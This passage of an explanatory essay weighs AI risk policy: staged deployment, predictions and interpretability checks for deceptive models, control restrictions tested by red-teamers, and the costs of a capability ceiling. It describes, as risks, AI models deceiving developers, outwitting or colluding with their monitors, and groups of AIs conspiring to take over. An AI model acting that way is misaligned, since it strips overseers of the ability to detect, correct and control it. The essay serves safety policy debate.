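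Carmakers also limit the damage while they learn. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports that engineers have known since the 1990s that safe test operation alone cannot show very high levels of safety. Bishop and colleagues therefore studied "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys its cars in stages. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), this contains the early risk, while safe operation gradually supports stronger predictions. The method suits cars because a small fleet can cause only a limited number of accidents. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage might do unlimited harm in its first deployment, even if few people had access to it.

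Still, steps that differ from one another need not get more dangerous. Marks expects critical tries to recur for only a limited number of rounds, until people either suffer a catastrophe or hand the problem over to AIs that can manage it from then on. Suppose the first step carries a 10 per cent risk and people learn enough from each step to halve the risk of the next. The total risk over five steps is about 18 per cent, and it never exceeds 19 per cent however many steps follow. If they learn nothing and each step carries a 10 per cent risk, the total reaches 41 per cent after five steps and keeps rising. Yudkowsky's side would add that the risk could grow with each step, because each new AI would be better at defeating the safeguards.

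### What could justify a step

People would have a better reason to proceed if they understood AI well enough to predict its behaviour beyond the range they had tested. The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* describes one possible success story in which governments require such understanding. A company whose model might be able to take over would have to show, by explaining how the model works internally, that the model was not deceiving its developers. Until researchers could do this, the company could not build anything stronger and would have to move resources into studying its existing models. This scenario depends on researchers having worked out by then how to test such understanding.

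Developers could check their understanding by publishing predictions about each new model before training it. A wrong theory with an even chance of getting each prediction right would get twenty right in a row about once in a million tries. Twenty correct predictions would therefore be much stronger evidence than twenty uneventful steps. This evidence would still come from weaker models, though, and the loss of Mars Observer shows that engineers can miss a fatal fault even when they understand the physics.

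Another justification would be safeguards that work whatever the AI wants. A developer could assume that its model is hostile, restrict what the model can reach, and test the restrictions by having people and other AIs try to defeat them. A great advantage of these tests is that they don't depend on the model being sincere. But the attackers must be at least as capable as the model, so the tests can support a modest increase in ability but not a leap to superintelligence.

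Monitoring has a similar limit. Collman and his co-authors observe that a stronger AI may outwit a weaker one that monitors it, and that a model may collude with a monitor that is a copy of itself. The researchers know of partial remedies but no robust one.

Developers might use AIs restricted in this way to do alignment research. Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on this, because the first AIs able to help might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay puts most hope in handing safety work over to AIs, but admits it is unclear what would count as the first critical try in that plan. It could be the whole handover, the first point at which the AIs could take over by conspiring, or the superintelligence they later build.

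People could also proceed if they had arranged the world so that no single AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith points out that no human today could take over the world without other people's cooperation. People's safety from would-be dictators therefore does not depend entirely on everyone having good motives. If AIs were limited in the same way, an alignment error could remain recoverable. But groups of AIs might still gain such an advantage, which Carlsmith considers harder to prevent.

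Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would keep up. They suggest that some technologies, such as biological weapons, may favour the attacker. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a time. For instance, AI might one day secure all critical computer networks, but only after a period in which it could already break into them. A government that relied on this justification would have to strengthen those defences before it raised the ceiling.

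### The price of waiting

A ceiling has drawbacks even if everyone obeys it. Scher and colleagues concede that theirs would mean forgoing beneficial uses of AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and giving up America's technological lead. Inspections might expose secrets, and a government could abuse its power to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a handful of people might control the first superintelligence if it obeyed them.

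A rough calculation can weigh the benefits of more advanced AI against the danger. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million preventable deaths. That is 0.75 per cent of the world's 8 billion people, so the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting. Larger medical benefits would weaken it, as would a high chance that a rival built the dangerous AI anyway.

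The delay would also have to make the next step safer, which waiting alone does not do. Under a ceiling, researchers would learn less about stronger AIs, and they might not work on the hard problems if the pressure to solve them faded. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but they would prepare for a pause of decades because nobody knows how hard alignment will be.
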